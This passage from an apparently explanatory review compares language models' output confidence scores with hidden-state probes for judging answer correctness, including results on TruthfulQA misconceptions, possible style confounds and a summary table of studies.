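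Villuri and colleagues argue that studies of written answers can't establish hidden knowledge unless they rule out what the text already reveals. They don't conclude that the hidden states contain nothing more than the text reveals. They ran their test on logic problems, not on the trivia or pronoun questions used by Orgad and colleagues, so it gives reason for caution about those earlier results but doesn't refute them. *Inside-Out* is less exposed to the objection because most of its candidate answers are short names and it compares answers to the same question.

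### Questions that invite misconceptions

A model's outputs might be a poor guide to what is true when the model has learned a popular error. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares P(True) with a hidden-state classifier on TruthfulQA and three more conventional datasets.

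Their classifier is simple. The model reads a question with a right or wrong answer, and the researchers take the hidden state of the last token. They reduce it to the few dimensions that vary most closely with the labels, then measure whether it lies nearer to the average right answer or the average wrong one. These are the AUCs for Qwen2-7B:

| Dataset | P(True) | Hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|
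| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 0.925 | 0.914 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |

On the three conventional datasets, the methods perform nearly equally, and P(True) needs no labels. The hidden-state classifier has a large lead only on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues explain that a model produces misconceptions with high confidence, so its outputs reflect what it has learned rather than what is correct. For example, a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give "Sydney" a high P(True).

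The AUC of 0.477 is weaker support for this explanation than it might seem. A model that always preferred the misconception would rank the wrong answers above the right ones and have an AUC near 0. An AUC near 0.5 means P(True) ranked neither the right nor the wrong answers higher overall, which could happen if the model shared some misconceptions and rejected others. Cho and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.64 for P(True) with the same model and dataset in another comparison, where the probe reached 0.94. The probe's lead on misconceptions is thus between 0.30 and 0.45, depending on the comparison.

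### Truth or the style of the dataset

If Qwen2-7B really believes a misconception, it is puzzling that a classifier can use the model's hidden states to identify it as wrong. The model may also store the correct fact, even though its output favours the popular error. Or the classifier may have learned from the labels what correct answers in this dataset tend to look like. For a question about what happens to someone who breaks a mirror, for example, the correct answer might be "Nothing in particular" and the wrong one "Seven years of bad luck". A classifier could learn to prefer the more cautious or dismissive answer without any information about mirrors.

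Results from the much smaller GPT-2 suggest that the classifiers' scores depend partly on the style of the answers. When Cho and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each dataset, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had an AUC of 0.77 on TruthfulQA but only 0.63 on SciQ, while Qwen2-7B did slightly better on SciQ (0.96) than on TruthfulQA (0.92). If both datasets required factual knowledge to the same degree, GPT-2 would probably not do so much better on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about misconceptions. On HaluEval, a fifth dataset with made-up wrong answers, even GPT-2 reached 0.98, probably because the right and wrong answers are written differently.

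Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions, also transferred poorly to the three conventional datasets, which cover ordinary facts. Their average AUCs on those datasets were between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. For Qwen2-7B the average was 0.66, while P(True) achieved 0.93 to 0.95 on the same datasets without training.

Cho and colleagues tested and rejected several surface explanations. A classifier that saw only the length of the answer had an AUC of 0.54. When they put phrases such as "Simply put" in front of the answers, their main classifier still reached 0.926 on new questions. This rules out a dependence on opening words, but the answers themselves stayed the same, so any difference in caution or tone remained. Their listed baselines do not include a classifier trained on the text alone, which would be the most direct test.

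Other results suggest that style isn't the whole explanation. Training on several datasets together raised Qwen2-7B's average AUC on a dataset left out of training from 0.66 to 0.905, so its hidden states must contain something that the datasets share. But these averages cover only the three conventional datasets, where the outputs also do well. The decisive experiment would be to train on those three and test on TruthfulQA. A method that looks for consistent answers without using correctness labels also reached 0.80 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B, but only 0.54 with GPT-2. Larger models therefore seem to represent the difference between correct and incorrect answers more clearly, though that difference may be in tone rather than truth.

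Experiments that change the hidden states are also inconclusive. When the researchers shifted Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction while it wrote answers, its error rate on TruthfulQA ranged from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Shifts along random directions had almost no effect. But the researchers counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct answers than with the incorrect ones, so a more cautious style could also lower the measured error rate.

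The classifier needed fairly few labels. On TruthfulQA, the one for Qwen2-7B reached an AUC of 0.78 with 25 labels, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. It was much less reliable on the model's own answers. On CSQA, the AUC was 0.957 when the researchers supplied the answers and 0.688 when the model chose them. The higher figure is more relevant to judging statements that someone else has written.

### Results by situation

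The models in these comparisons have at most 15 billion parameters. Probes also need access to hidden states, which closed models generally don't provide. The table gives leads in AUC unless otherwise noted, and they aren't directly comparable across rows because the tasks and the amounts of training data differ.

| Situation | What was compared | Which did better | Needed for the output score | Needed for the probe |
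|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false and neither statements about cities (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | Zero-shot prompting and sAwMIL | Probe, by 0.52 in MCC | Token probabilities, no labels | Hidden states, thousands of labelled statements |
| Errors in freely written answers (Orgad and colleagues) | Best output score and probe | Probe, by 0.04 to 0.33; rarely ahead on a new dataset | Token probabilities, no labels | Hidden states, labelled answers from the same dataset |
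| Many answers to one difficult question (Gekhman and colleagues) | P(True) and probe | Probe, by 40% on average in relative terms | Token probabilities, no labels | Hidden states, 2,000 questions with labelled answers |
| Proposed logical conclusions (Villuri and colleagues) | Margin and probe | Probe, by 0.076 at 0.6B, 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B | Token probabilities; no labels for the ranking | Hidden states, about 1,160 labelled conclusions |
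| Short grid paths, 0.6B model (Villuri and colleagues) | Margin and probe | Probe, by 0.118 | Token probabilities; no labels for the ranking | Hidden states, labelled positions |
| Conclusions the 4B model wrote itself (Villuri and colleagues) | Visible text features and probe | Text features, by about 0.13 | Written answers and labels, no token probabilities | Hidden states and labels |
| Science, factual claims and common sense (Cho and colleagues) | P(True) and hidden-state classifier | Nearly equal: from 0.011 in favour of P(True) to 0.032 in favour of the classifier | Token probabilities, no labels | Hidden states, hundreds of labelled answers |
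| Common misconceptions (Cho and colleagues) | P(True) and hidden-state classifier | Classifier, by 0.30 to 0.45, possibly helped by style | Token probabilities, no labels | Hidden states, hundreds of labelled answers |
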